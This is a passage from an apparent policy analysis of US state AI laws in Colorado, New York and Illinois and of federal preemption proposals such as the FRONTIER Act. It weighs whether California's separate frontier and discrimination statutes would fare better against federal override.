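Colorado's law never took effect. In 2025 the legislature delayed it by five months, to the end of June 2026 (StateScoop, *California's high-risk AI bill fails to advance*, 2025). A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. The bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

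Colorado's replacement law leaves out the old law's impact assessments, risk-management programs and duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Developers must give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must tell people when they use the technology. Someone who receives an unfavorable decision can correct wrong data and ask for human review.

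These duties begin on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general must write some of the detailed rules by then, and those rules were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

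The new Colorado law closely resembles the last version of AB 1018. Both give deployers 30 days to explain an adverse outcome and, until 2030, give companies 60 days to fix most violations. California legislators added those two provisions in August 2026, three months after Polis signed the Colorado law, so they may well have copied them from Colorado. Business groups in both states may also have asked for the same provisions.

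Colorado helps test the worry that catastrophic risk drew attention away from discrimination in California. Colorado had no frontier law to compete for attention, but its discrimination law still shrank to roughly the same scope as what remained of AB 1018. Business opposition and compliance costs seem enough to explain why such laws get weaker.

Colorado's weaker bill passed easily, while California's AB 1018 died. CalChamber's main complaint about AB 1018 was that it covered software that only assists human decisions. But Colorado's law also covers such software if it has more than a trivial influence on the outcome, and it has no exemption for small organizations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's bill may have passed more easily because businesses there faced a stricter law if it failed. In California, businesses that opposed AB 1018 could defeat it and face only existing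 laws and the privacy agency's narrower rules.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it doesn't regulate hiring or lending. At first, this looks like strong evidence that separation is a natural choice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the two laws' definitions are largely the same. Unlike SB 53, the New York law requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

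But California's law influenced New York's. New York lawmakers passed their bill before SB 53 became law, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. A state that copies SB 53 leaves out the same subjects, whatever California's reasons for omitting them.

New York doesn't appear to have paired the RAISE Act with a broad state law on automated decisions by private companies. The closest equivalent is a New York City law from 2021 that requires bias audits of some hiring software. The city council passed that law four years before the state legislature passed the RAISE Act, so the two are unlikely to be parts of one plan.

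Illinois is more like California because it has both kinds of law at the state level. It regulates AI in employment through an amendment to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. Its frontier law, SB 315, followed in July and requires annual outside audits from 2028, which California removed from SB 53. Legislators added each subject to the body of law where it seemed to fit, as the institutional-habit explanation predicts. But SB 315 otherwise follows SB 53 closely, so at most the employment law is independent of California.

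The comparison relies on very few independent cases. New York, Illinois and the federal drafts all borrow from SB 53. Colorado's 2024 law came a year after AB 331 and uses many of the same concepts. Even the EU isn't fully independent, since its representative in San Francisco met the legislators who introduced the California bills, and many of the same AI companies lobby in both places. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of coalitions from the other differences between the EU, Colorado and California.

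### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that restrict AI. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the proposal named AI models and automated decision systems together, so it would have threatened both groups of California measures. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Zhang and colleagues point out that an executive order generally can't preempt state laws without an act of Congress. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration returned to the Colorado law in a July 2026 proposal, even though the state had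 already repealed it.

In Congress, by contrast, the main bipartisan proposals would preempt frontier laws and mostly spare laws on automated decisions. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office says that the override would not affect laws on the use or deployment of AI, or laws of general applicability. In exchange, large frontier developers would have federal duties modeled on the state laws and would undergo outside audits.

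Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its preemption clause covers catastrophic risk rather than model development in general. According to BillTrack50, states could not impose new duties on AI developers about risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, but would keep their authority over matters such as consumer protection. The clause would probably block several of the changes to SB 53 that Newsom's advisers recommended in November. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It went to House committees the day it was introduced, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows.

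In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The House proposals draw almost the same line as California, but for a different stated reason. In a March 2026 framework, the White House argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That is a principled argument for separating the two subjects, but it implies that California shouldn't have a frontier law. Newsom rejected a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047.

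Bargaining also influenced the House proposals. LawAI, which analyzes AI law, reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to back the bill. An override that spares state laws on discrimination was probably easier for a Democrat to accept than the 2025 proposal.

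### Whether separate statutes are safer from preemption

If California had put SB 53 and AB 1018 into one statute and Congress then passed the June draft, the federal law would probably override the duty to publish a safety framework, because that duty regulates model development. It would probably leave in place an applicant's right to an explanation, because that right concerns the use of AI. Combining the laws would not necessarily have invalidated both, since courts often strike down one part of a statute and keep the rest if the rest can work alone.

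Whether a federal bill would override a state duty depends more on what the duty requires than on which statute contains it. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment, and that requirements to change how a company trains or tests a model before release are especially hard to classify. If California required AI companies to test general-purpose models for bias before release, the June draft might override that duty even if it were in a civil rights law. The FRONTIER Act would be less likely to override it, because bias testing isn't about catastrophic risk.

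Separate statutes have some practical advantages. A lawsuit against a discrimination law, like the one in Colorado, is less likely to delay frontier rules if they are in a different act. Separate laws also face different opponents in Washington, because the administration has concentrated on algorithmic discrimination and the House proposals on frontier models. Separation would have made little difference under a ban as broad as the one proposed in 2025.

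No California lawmaker is known to have given any of this as a reason for separate bills. It also can't explain why the bills were separate in the first place, because AB 2930 and SB 1047 were both pending in February 2024, more than a year before Congress took up the ten-year ban. SB 53's clause on federal incident-reporting standards shows that the bill's drafters were planning for federal rules by September 2025, but the clause doesn't concern discrimination.
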